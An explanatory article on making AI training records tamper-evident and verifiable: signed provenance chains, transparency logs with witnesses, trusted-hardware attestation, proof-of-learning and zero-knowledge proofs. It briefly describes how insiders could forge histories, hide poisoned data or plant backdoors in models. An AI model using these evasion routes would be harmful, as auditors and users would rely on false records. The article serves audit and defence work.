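Ordinary computer logs may not show who changed a file. *Machine Learning Attack Series*, a set of blog posts about attacks on a model called Husky AI, describes an attacker who swaps the model file for one with a backdoor and then denies it. It recommends Linux's audit log, which in a demonstration recorded when someone copied the model file, with which program and from which account. The account was "ubuntu", a default name on many rented machines. If several engineers share that account, the log can't show which of them copied the file.

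Signatures may also become less reliable with age. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) points out that hospitals and financial institutions routinely keep audit logs for ten years or longer, and that a future quantum computer might be able to forge the signatures now in common use. Developers can add a second, quantum-resistant signature to new records and re-sign the old ones. The re-signing has to happen in a trusted environment, because whoever re-signs a record could also change it.

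Auditors can detect some omissions. If the contractor's last entry has the hash of a set of 10,000 letters and the firm's first entry starts from a different set of 9,600, an auditor can tell that a step is missing, though not what happened in it. In Audita, each message cites the hashes of the messages it responds to, so deleting one of those leaves a citation to a missing message. Neither method reveals an event that no entry refers to, such as a phone call in which a manager tells the engineer to drop some letters.

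Software can also leave things out when nobody intends to hide them. NovaFabric discards events if recording them would delay the agent, and it can't yet record some kinds of event. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected call to a model or tool, but its average completeness score was 65%.

No calculation on the record can show whether the 400 scans were blank. But if someone later finds the letters in a backup, the signature will make it hard for the engineer to blame anyone else for the false statement.

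### A threat model that includes insiders

*The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) notes that early provenance systems served scientists, who more or less trust each other. It presents a scheme for people who have reasons to distrust each other.

In one malpractice example, a doctor sends a patient to a specialist, who misreads her test results. A third doctor treats her based on the mistake, her health suffers, and she sues the first and third doctors. All three doctors handled the patient's records legitimately, but the specialist now wants to change the diagnosis in them. If the specialist had been innocent, the other two might have wanted to alter the records to shift the blame.

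In Hasan and colleagues' threat model, people edit a document on their own computers, which they fully control. They then pass it on with its provenance chain, a chronological list of entries. The adversaries include insiders, who may add or remove entries, disown an entry they made, or attach a chain to the wrong document. They may also collude. Auditors check the chain, and some can read its confidential parts.

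The scheme doesn't ensure that software records every action, and it doesn't stop anyone from throwing away the whole chain. Hasan and colleagues think that throwing away the chain matters less in many trades, because buyers are suspicious of goods without a history. A farmer has little to gain from selling a cow with no records, but might want to remove the one entry showing that a sick cow had lived in his feedlot.

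That is less reassuring for AI models, because about 70% of those on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. A developer who throws away a model's history will therefore hardly stand out.

### The chained checksum

Each entry in the scheme ends with a checksum that depends on the one before it:

Cᵢ = Signᵢ(hash(Uᵢ, Wᵢ, Kᵢ) | Cᵢ₋₁)

The symbols mean the following:

- Uᵢ identifies who made entry i, and can include the computer, the program and the time.
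- Wᵢ is a log of the changes, usually encrypted, with a hash of the resulting document.
- Kᵢ contains the keys that authorised auditors need to read Wᵢ, encrypted so that only they can use them.
- Cᵢ₋₁ is the checksum of the previous entry, and the vertical bar means that the two values are joined end to end.
- Signᵢ means that the person who made entry i signs the result with their private key.

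The paper writes the document's hash as a separate item in the formula and can also include the signer's public key. Assuming that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, Hasan and colleagues argue that an audit will detect each of these:

- One adversary removes other people's entries from the beginning or middle of the chain, or adds entries there.
- Two colluding adversaries insert entries between their own in the name of someone who isn't colluding.
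- Colluding adversaries remove an honest person's entry from between their own, after another honest person has added a later entry.
- Someone attaches a valid chain to a different document, or changes a document without adding an entry.

People can't disown entries they have signed. The paper's guarantee that a mismatch between a document and its chain will be detected applies only after an auditor who can read every entry has checked them.

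The scheme adds little to the running time of most programs. Hasan and colleagues' slides report an overhead of 1% to 15% for most realistic workloads, and the paper reports 1% to 13%. One workload with more than 80% writes had an overhead of up to 36% when the computer wrote the chain straight to disk, and about 6.5% when it held the chain in memory first. *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009), the journal version, reports 12% to 16% when the software also tracks every file read.

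These experiments used ordinary files on 2009 computers, but the results are encouraging for models. Model files are large, and writing a 100 MB file from start to finish took 13.3 seconds instead of 13.1.

### A chain with three entries

Suppose the hospital, the contractor and the firm each add one entry to the history of the discharge letters. The hospital records the export of 10,000 letters, the contractor records the labelling, and the firm records that it dropped 400 letters about patients over 80. Writing E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the contents of the entries, the checksums are:

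C₁ = Sign_hospital(hash(E₁))

C₂ = Sign_contractor(hash(E₂) | C₁)

C₃ = Sign_firm(hash(E₃) | C₂)

The contractor later wants to hide that a trainee labelled the last batch. It edits E₂ and signs again, producing a new, valid C₂. But the firm calculated C₃ from the old C₂, so C₃ no longer passes the check, and the contractor can't repair it without the firm's key. Someone with no keys couldn't even produce a valid C₂.

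The firm has more freedom because its entry is the last one. It can delete E₃, go back to C₂ and sign a new entry saying that the 400 letters were blank scans. The new chain is still valid, because the first part of a valid chain is always valid. The firm could also delete its entry and return all 10,000 letters as if it had never touched them. Hasan, Sion and Winslett explain in *Secure Provenance* that someone who can read the last entry can use its log of changes to restore the previous version of the document. If that log includes the deleted letters, an auditor with permission to read it could see that they weren't blank, but the hospital might not allow the firm to keep the letters.

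If the hospital cooperated, the firm could go back to C₁ and leave out the contractor. Once the clinic adds a fourth entry based on C₃, this works only if the clinic cooperates too.

Someone who holds all three private keys can rewrite the chain from the beginning. A firm could easily hold all three if it ran the record-keeping software for its suppliers and stored their keys on its own server.

### An outside witness

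Suppose the clinic's auditor asked for C₃ on the day of the sale and kept a copy. The checksum is short and reveals nothing about the patients. A year later, the chain has nine entries. The auditor checks all the signatures, then checks that the third checksum matches the stored copy.

| What someone does after the sale | Caught by the signatures alone | Caught with the stored C₃ |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor edits and re-signs its entry | Yes | Yes |
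| The firm replaces its entry with a false one | No, if no later entries depend on it | Yes |
| The firm cuts off its entry and restores the letters | No | Yes |
| Someone with every key rewrites the whole chain | No | Yes |
| The firm deletes more letters and never records it | No, if the chain stays with the old version | No, if the chain stays with the old version |

In the last row, the firm keeps the recorded dataset for auditors and trains on a smaller, unrecorded copy.

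A stored checksum protects only the entries that came before it. If the auditor collects one on the first of each month, the firm has up to a month to revise its most recent entries. The auditor also has to keep each checksum somewhere the firm can't change it. This protects well against an account that someone makes up after an accident, but it can't detect lies in the firm's original entries.

### Transparency logs

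A firm that handles many models may add thousands of entries a day, and sending every checksum to every customer would be a nuisance. A transparency log combines them into one short value, using a structure called a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

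The operator can prove that an entry is in the log the same way the firm could reveal a single entry of its record to the clinic's auditor. Given the third entry, the auditor needs only h₄ and H(h₁, h₂) to recompute the root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, that comes to 640 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's, so the operator has only added entries at the end. Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that identify websites, uses such logs on a very large scale.

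The operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose the software firm runs its own log, and entry 812 records the result of a safety test. The firm could show the regulator a version in which the model failed and show customers a version in which it passed. Each version has its own root, and every proof in that version is valid against that root.

Kao proves that if the hash and signature methods are sound, nobody can feasibly produce two valid logs with the same summary, or root, but different entries. The regulator and a customer who hold the same root can therefore be confident that they have seen the same log. But they will notice that they hold different roots for the same day only if they compare them. As Seyedkazemi Ardebili recounts, the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this danger but left the method of comparing roots to future work.

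In a later method called witness cosigning, independent witnesses make the comparison. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the new log extends the old one. Regulators and customers reject any root without enough witness signatures.

Suppose there are n witnesses and a root needs k signatures. For two conflicting roots to be accepted, at least

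2k − n

witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness wouldn't do. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, a single dishonest witness can be enough to make the deception work. Requiring four signatures raises the number to three. The disadvantage is that nobody can accept new roots if two witnesses are offline.

NovaFabric uses witness cosigning, but many commercial tools lack even a tamper-evident log. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for tracing AI agents, including ones from the makers of MLflow and Weights & Biases. None offered cryptographic evidence of tampering with stored records.

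### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a shared ledger with no single operator. Many computers keep copies, and each block of entries includes a hash of the previous block. Lüthi and colleagues, who built their provenance system on the Ethereum blockchain, write that information stored there is immutable and that "false modifications are impossible".

This is nearly true of changes to existing entries. Someone who controlled most of a blockchain's network could rewrite its recent history, but that would be extremely expensive on a large public blockchain.

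A blockchain does much less to keep false entries out. In Lüthi and colleagues' system, a user registers a dataset or model by supplying its hash, a description, a download address and a list of its parents. The software records that user as the maintainer but cannot check whether the list of parents is right. If the firm left the hospital's letters off the list, the blockchain would preserve the incomplete version.

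The art trade has the same problem. In a comment on the blog post *How I became Leonardo da Vinci on the blockchain* (2018), a reader points out that a blockchain doesn't stop people from registering events that never happened, getting the details wrong, or leaving out events that did happen.

Lüthi and colleagues also mention SmartProvenance, a system in which the people involved vote on each change before it enters the ledger. Voting helps if the voters have seen the work, but a voter who has only the firm's description of 400 blank scans has little reason to reject the change.

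Their own system also keeps the data in encrypted storage outside the blockchain, because a blockchain can't hold large files. If the firm deletes a dataset from that storage, the auditor still has its permanent hash, but nobody can inspect the data. For a few organisations that know each other, a transparency log with independent witnesses probably gives most of the same protection more cheaply.

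### Two cases involving insiders

Few cases of alleged sabotage from inside an AI developer have been publicly reported. In one, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had sacked an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company said its commercial models were unaffected and denied reports of more than $10 million in damage.

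In November 2024, ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Insurance Journal (2024) describes such a large claim against an intern as unusual in China. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that an internal memo alleged the intern was unhappy with how resources were allocated and had tampered with code in June and July, disrupting a research project's training.

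These statements identify a person, a period and a project, but not the logs that led ByteDance to these conclusions. An anonymous website, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, makes more detailed accusations, which remain unproven. It alleges that the intern altered PyTorch inside containers (packaged software environments) and that the version-control system Git did not track those changes. It also alleges that the intern attended meetings where colleagues were trying to find the fault, and adapted the attack to their methods.

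If that is what happened, the Git history could have been intact and still shown nothing wrong. Hashing the whole software environment at the start of each run would have revealed that two runs of supposedly identical code used different versions of PyTorch.

ByteDance keeps the logs and is also a party to the lawsuit. A court would have more reason to trust the logs if ByteDance had given their checksums to an outsider before the dispute began.

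The other case concerns the instructions given to a finished model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said on X that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. That February, users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that change on an employee who hadn't asked for approval.

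In the May case, xAI could establish when the instructions changed and that nobody had properly reviewed the change. Its statement didn't name the person responsible, and the public had to take xAI's word for the rest. The company said it would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub and add checks to stop employees changing them without review. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders keep dated copies, which makes it harder for xAI to rewrite the published history, but it doesn't prove that Grok is running the published version.

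### Separated duties and independent custody

Long before transparency logs, companies limited what one dishonest employee could do through separation of duties, which means dividing up a task so that no one person can both do something wrong and hide it. In the software firm, the engineer who edits the dataset would have no control over the log, and a colleague would have to approve every deletion. *Machine Learning Attack Series* recommends quickly copying log entries to another machine, because an attacker may delete or alter the originals. This protects against the engineer only if someone else administers the other machine.

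A firm can also divide a secret key among several people. Hasan and colleagues suggest this for confidential entries, so that reading them requires at least k auditors, or one auditor from each of several groups, to cooperate. The firm could protect its signing key in a similar way so that the head of engineering couldn't sign a new history alone.

Independent custody means giving records, or evidence about them, to another organisation. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes a recent design called Notarized Agents, in which online services sign receipts for the requests they receive from an AI agent. The same approach could work for datasets. The contractor would sign a receipt for the letters it got from the hospital, and the firm would sign one for the labelled letters. If the firm later left the contractor out of the history, the contractor could produce the firm's receipt.

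All these arrangements depend on people not colluding. Suppose an engineer and an approver would each falsify a record 5% of the time when it suited them. If their decisions were independent, both would do so only 0.25% of the time. But they may share a manager who wants the model released by Friday, in which case the approval may add very little protection.

Colluding insiders can also frame a colleague. Du and Chen describe a group with valid keys who secretly agree to behave normally unless a message from that colleague is present. If it is, one of them issues a harmful command and cites the message as the reason. Every signature is genuine, and rerunning the events confirms that no harm would have occurred without the colleague's message.

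Du and Chen's solution is to find people at fault only if they contributed to the harm and broke a rule that was on record beforehand. They prove that colluders can't make a rule-abiding colleague look guilty under this test, provided that all communication goes through the recorded channel and nobody steals a key. The first condition fails if colluders make arrangements in person.

Separate organisations can also share an interest in hiding the truth. The hospital may not want anyone to know that it supplied badly exported letters, the contractor wants to be paid for labelling them, and the firm wants to sell the model. If they agree on a false history before the clinic's auditor receives the first checksum, they can sign it with their own keys, and every signature will be valid. Three organisations would find it harder to keep the agreement secret than two colleagues in one office, and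 one of them may eventually have a reason to reveal it. Until then, the auditor would need evidence from outside their control to detect the false history.

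## Evidence that does not rest on the record keeper's word

If the software firm keeps its full set of 8,600 letters for auditors but trains on a smaller copy, an auditor can't detect the switch from the firm's signatures or a stored checksum. The auditor needs evidence about the training run itself. Special hardware can provide some by signing a statement of what it ran. The auditor could also repeat parts of the training, or ask the firm for a mathematical proof that it trained the model as stated.

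### A training step inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or change what happens inside it. The processor hashes the code it loads there and signs the hash with a key that should never leave the hardware. The chip's manufacturer has certified that key. The signed statement is called an attestation, and the firm's staff can't produce one by hand.

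Spoczynski and colleagues built their framework, Atlas, around such attestations. If the firm used Atlas to fine-tune its model, the process would go like this:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes everything that goes into the step, including the letters, the base model, the training code and the settings.
2. The client looks up each input in a transparency log. It checks who signed for the input, whether the hash has the expected value, and whether the attestations for earlier steps are in order.
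3. The training code runs inside the trusted execution environment, while the client records changes to the weights and settings.
4. The client hashes the new weights, puts all the hashes and a description of the environment into one statement, and signs it with a key generated inside the protected environment.
5. The statement includes the hash of the attestation for each input, which links it to the earlier steps.
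6. The client sends the statement to the log, where the clinic's auditor can find it.

If the firm trained on the smaller copy, the statement would contain that copy's hash, which wouldn't match the dataset in the firm's record.

The prototype runs on Intel processors and works with Kubeflow, a widely used system for running machine learning jobs. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. In preliminary tests, the prototype added less than 8% to training time, and most of the added time went to writing the records. These jobs were much smaller than training a large base model, and the team planned more thorough measurements.

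The auditor no longer has to trust the firm's account of the run, but does have to trust whoever operates the log, which also stores the expected hashes, and whoever runs the verification service. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. They exclude side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from clues such as timing) and physical attacks.

Excluding physical attacks is a serious limitation when the suspect owns the machine. A firm that trains on its own servers can open the case and connect its own hardware. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Laminator* that anyone with leaked attestation keys could sign false attestations, which would undermine the whole mechanism. The auditor would be safer if the firm rented its machines from a cloud company with no stake in the model, as long as the company's staff didn't help the firm cheat.

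### Proving a score without showing the data

Laminator uses trusted hardware to prove that a model or dataset has the property a firm claims. A short program called a measurer runs inside the protected environment and calculates, for example, the share of women in a training set or the difference in approval rates between two groups. The processor then signs the result together with the hashes of the model and data. This lets the clinic check a fairness score without seeing the letters or the weights.

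Attestations are more useful in combination. One could show that the firm trained its model on a certain dataset, another that 30% of the people in that dataset belong to group B, and a third that the model reached a certain accuracy on an agreed test set. Because all three include hashes, the auditor can check that they refer to the same model and data.

Duddu and colleagues tested the system on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. Measuring and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, but the baseline training already ran inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, which is slow. A model with just under 2 million weights took about 59 hours to train on 37,500 reviews.

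Signing individual answers adds proportionally more time. The smallest model tested took 0.75 milliseconds to answer a query, and attesting the answer added about 30 milliseconds. This fell to about 0.9 milliseconds when the hardware attested a signing key once and that key was then used to sign each answer.

An attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but the computation may still be the wrong one. If the measurer has a bug, the processor signs a wrong number, so somebody has to examine and approve each measurer. Duddu and colleagues also treat a dataset's origin as something their system can't measure. A trusted outside body has to certify it, so this part of the history still depends on someone's word.

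### Graphics processors and data on disk

Most training of large models takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), which Laminator doesn't use. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but its attestations don't cover the GPU's own work. Newer hardware makes this coverage possible, because NVIDIA's H100 and later Blackwell GPUs can attest to their own configuration. Google's and Microsoft's clouds support GPUs with this feature.

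In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined an Intel processor with one H100 and also addressed a weakness they saw in Atlas. A large dataset doesn't fit into protected memory, so the training program keeps fetching records from an ordinary disk. An attacker who controls the disk could supply the correct file while the software hashes it, then swap some records before the training program reads them.

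Their solution is to hash each record at the moment training reads it and multiply the results:

H = ∏ h(dᵢ, i)^nᵢ mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns the record and its position into a large number, nᵢ is the number of times training reads dᵢ, and q is a large prime number. "Mod q" means keeping the remainder after dividing by q.

Training usually reads records in random order, but multiplying their values gives the same result in any order. Suppose three records have the values 3, 5 and 7, and q is 101. The product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by q. If an attacker replaces the second record with one whose value is 6, the remainder becomes 25. Including each record's position when computing its value exposes an attacker who answers a request for record 7 with record 12.

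The extra cost depends on the task:

| Task | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Preparing 1% of a collection of books | 236 seconds | 379 seconds |
| Asking Llama-3.1-8B one question | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Asking it 50 questions in one session | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

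Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever happens to it next, so the relative overhead is high for quick jobs such as data preparation and low for training. The overhead is high for the single question because the system has to hash the whole model first.

Both columns are for a machine already running in its protected mode, which itself adds overhead. Allen and colleagues say this overhead can be substantial for training, while Spoczynski and colleagues cite fine-tuning tests in which it stayed below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

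Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits into one GPU's memory, and they leave proofs for training spread over many machines to future work. Their proofs therefore don't cover a training run like Olmo 3's, though one GPU would be enough for the software firm's small fine-tuning job. Their work also excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between a processor and its memory.

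### Rerunning selected steps

An auditor without access to such hardware can repeat some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a method for this in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly to settle disputes over who trained a model. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. The developer also records the training settings, which examples were used in each step, and hashes of those examples.

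The verifier first checks where the training started. If the starting weights are supposed to be random, the verifier runs a statistical test to check whether they look random. If they came from a base model, the base model needs its own proof. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data. For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k training steps that followed it, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the later checkpoint.

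Large changes in a model's weights are the best ones to check because genuine training tends to proceed in small steps, while a forger who takes shortcuts is likely to leave a jump.

Suppose the firm trains for three passes of 1,000 steps each and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the 30 checkpoints take up 420 GB. If the verifier checks one interval per pass, that means rerunning 300 of the 3,000 steps, a tenth of the training. With S steps per pass, E passes and Q intervals checked per pass, the share of the data that the firm should expect to show the verifier is

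1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E = 1 − (1 − 0.1)³ ≈ 27%

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much work as training the model. Later research, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found otherwise. Part of the difficulty is deciding how closely two huge sets of weights must match. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the verifier reduces the difference between them to a single distance, so several different checkpoints can pass.

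The method is also designed to stop the wrong opponent for an audit: someone who wants credit for a model without paying to train one. A developer who wants to hide poisoned or illegally obtained data may be willing to spend more on a false history than honest training would cost.

### Testing whether the stated data fit the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) consider this kind of developer in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with one another.

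One test relies on the fact that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. For an example d and a set of weights W, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen examples) − (loss on d)

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the firm says that it used a certain batch of letters just before the fifth checkpoint, M should jump for those letters at that checkpoint. In experiments with GPT-2 and models of up to 1 billion weights, the jump was, on average, where the true history said it should be. The test needs only about 1% of the examples.

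This can reveal that the firm reported more data than it used. When Choi and colleagues secretly left out 5% of the data for one part of a GPT-2 run, the test distinguished that part from one trained on all the reported data. But they trained on 8.8 billion tokens in a single pass, and the test may need adjusting for a smaller dataset that a developer uses many times, as the firm might with its 8,600 letters.

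Another rule prevents developers from choosing a convenient starting point or order for the data. The developer has to derive both from a seed s, calculated from the hashes of all the examples:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

The developer may choose only r, a 32-bit number that allows several runs on the same data. Changing one character in one letter gives a completely different seed, so a developer can't easily work backwards from the finished weights to a false dataset. The rule should also hinder the attack described by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which a dishonest trainer hides a backdoor in specially chosen random numbers.

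The tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any reruns. The verifier would use reruns to find undeclared data, since nobody can test whether a model has memorised a document they don't know about. In the experiments, rerunning a suspicious part of the training exposed an undeclared addition of computer code equal to 5% of that part's data.

An attack with 250 poisoned documents would be far smaller. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't detect small additions or the backdoors these might create. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, the last round of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, because some of the data are generated during training. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a starting point and don't claim that the tests can withstand every attack. The firm also has to trust the verifier with its letters and weights.

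### Why training rarely repeats exactly

Even if a developer fixes the seeds and the order of the data, two runs will usually give slightly different weights. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. On a computer that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Processors that split up a calculation in different ways produce many such differences, which accumulate over later training steps.

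This is why Allen and colleagues call it infeasible, "even in principle", to check a model's weights against a record of its training. But an auditor can restart from each saved checkpoint, so that the differences have only a short time to build up. Choi and colleagues adopt a measure from earlier research that divides the remaining difference by the distance the weights moved:

2‖Ŵ − W‖ / (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

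W₀ is the earlier checkpoint, W is the later checkpoint the developer reported, and Ŵ is the verifier's result. If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both runs and W and Ŵ are 0.2 apart, the value is 2%. The verifier sets the limit by measuring how much honest reruns differ.

Some researchers are trying to remove the differences. Duddu and colleagues cite a scheme by Srivastava and others that aims to make training deterministic and reduce discrepancies between types of hardware. If such methods become practical for large models, auditors could demand an exact match. Trusted hardware avoids the problem because its attestation describes the original training run, so nobody has to repeat it.

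"Even in principle" therefore goes too far, although the objection still partly holds for security. A tolerance that allows for rounding also allows for small deliberate changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect slight modifications to the weights, which an attacker might use to insert a backdoor. That limitation is acceptable when an auditor wants to know whether the firm used most of the letters, but not when the auditor is looking for a backdoor.

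### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A firm could use one to show that it has a dataset with a particular hash, and that running a particular training procedure on that dataset produces a model with another particular hash. The firm's software turns the arithmetic of training into a large set of equations and calculates a proof that the firm's secret data and weights satisfy them. The auditor checks the proof, which usually takes much less work than the training did.

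The auditor doesn't see the letters or the weights, and doesn't have to trust the firm, a cloud company or a chip manufacturer. But the cryptography must be sound, and the equations must describe the training procedure correctly.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Duddu and colleagues report a 2023 result for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. With 262,144 records of 1,024 values each, one pass through the data took 72 seconds, including the proof. Neural networks are much harder, partly because some of their steps are not additions or multiplications and are awkward to turn into equations.

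Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which proving a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network, took about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving all 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, and GPT-2 has over ten times as many weights as the version of VGG11 that Duddu and colleagues trained. Researchers have also built proofs for fine-tuning language models, which takes fewer steps than training one from scratch.

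### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they cost and whom they leave the auditor trusting:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Reported cost | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested training (Atlas) | The stated code turned the stated inputs into these weights | Under 8% more training time | The hardware, the log's operator, the verification service and whoever has physical access |
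| Attested measurement (Laminator) | An approved program calculated this score from this model and dataset | At most 0.35% more time for an accuracy score | The hardware and whoever approved the program |
| Proof-of-learning | The selected steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, within a tolerance | Storing checkpoints and rerunning the selected steps | That the steps nobody reran are genuine |
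| Choi and colleagues' tests | The stated data fit the checkpoints | About 1.3% of the training computation, plus reruns | That there are no small additions or changes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated procedure turned the hashed data into these weights | About 15 minutes per step for VGG11 | The cryptography and the equations |

For the firm's model, attested training on a rented GPU is probably the best choice. It adds only a few minutes to a job of a few hours, and the firm doesn't have to show its letters to anyone. The auditor could also compare the finished weights with the publisher's base model, which would give independent evidence of where the training started.

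This evidence helps only if the clinic looks at it before installing the model. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an automatic gate that checks signed claims about a model before an organisation uses it. The gate admits the model, blocks it, or quarantines it if evidence is missing. They haven't yet reported any tests of the gate.

### When the label is false

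Suppose one of the hospital's letters reports a dangerous blood test result, and the contractor mistakenly labels it "routine". The firm trains on the labelled letter and honestly describes everything it did.

None of these four checks shows whether a label is true, so a model trained on a false label can pass them all. With trusted hardware, the processor signs the hash of the file that contains the false label. A verifier who reruns the training uses the same label and reaches the same checkpoint. Choi and colleagues' tests show that the model trained on the letter, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the file with this hash went into the training.

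Recording a claim on a blockchain doesn't prove it either, as Allen and colleagues point out. In *Attestream*, Oda (2026) describes a system for selling data in which buyers must register the hash of each model they train on the data to keep receiving it. But the system can't verify that a hash belongs to a real model. At the prices Oda assumes, a buyer could register a meaningless hash on Ethereum's main network for about $3.54. Oda suggests adding a proof of training, which would show that the model was real but not that the data were correct.

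Trusted computing can sometimes prove where data came from. Allen and colleagues describe a program that fetches a weather report and proves which website it came from. The proof is still valid if the website wrongly reports rain in New York. Similarly, the firm could prove that a letter came from the hospital's own system, but not that the hospital recorded the right test result.

Some false claims are easier to expose because a program can check them. If the firm says the 400 letters it dropped were blank scans, a measurer could compare the files from before and after the deletion and count how many of the missing letters contained text. The hospital would need to have signed the hash of the original 10,000 letters, because otherwise the firm could substitute a file with 400 blank pages.

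A clinician has to check the labels, because whether a patient needed urgent follow-up is a medical judgement. That means rereading the letter and perhaps looking up the patient's other results. Trusted hardware could select the letters at random, so that the firm couldn't choose ones it knew were labelled correctly. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 60 letters would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled letter.
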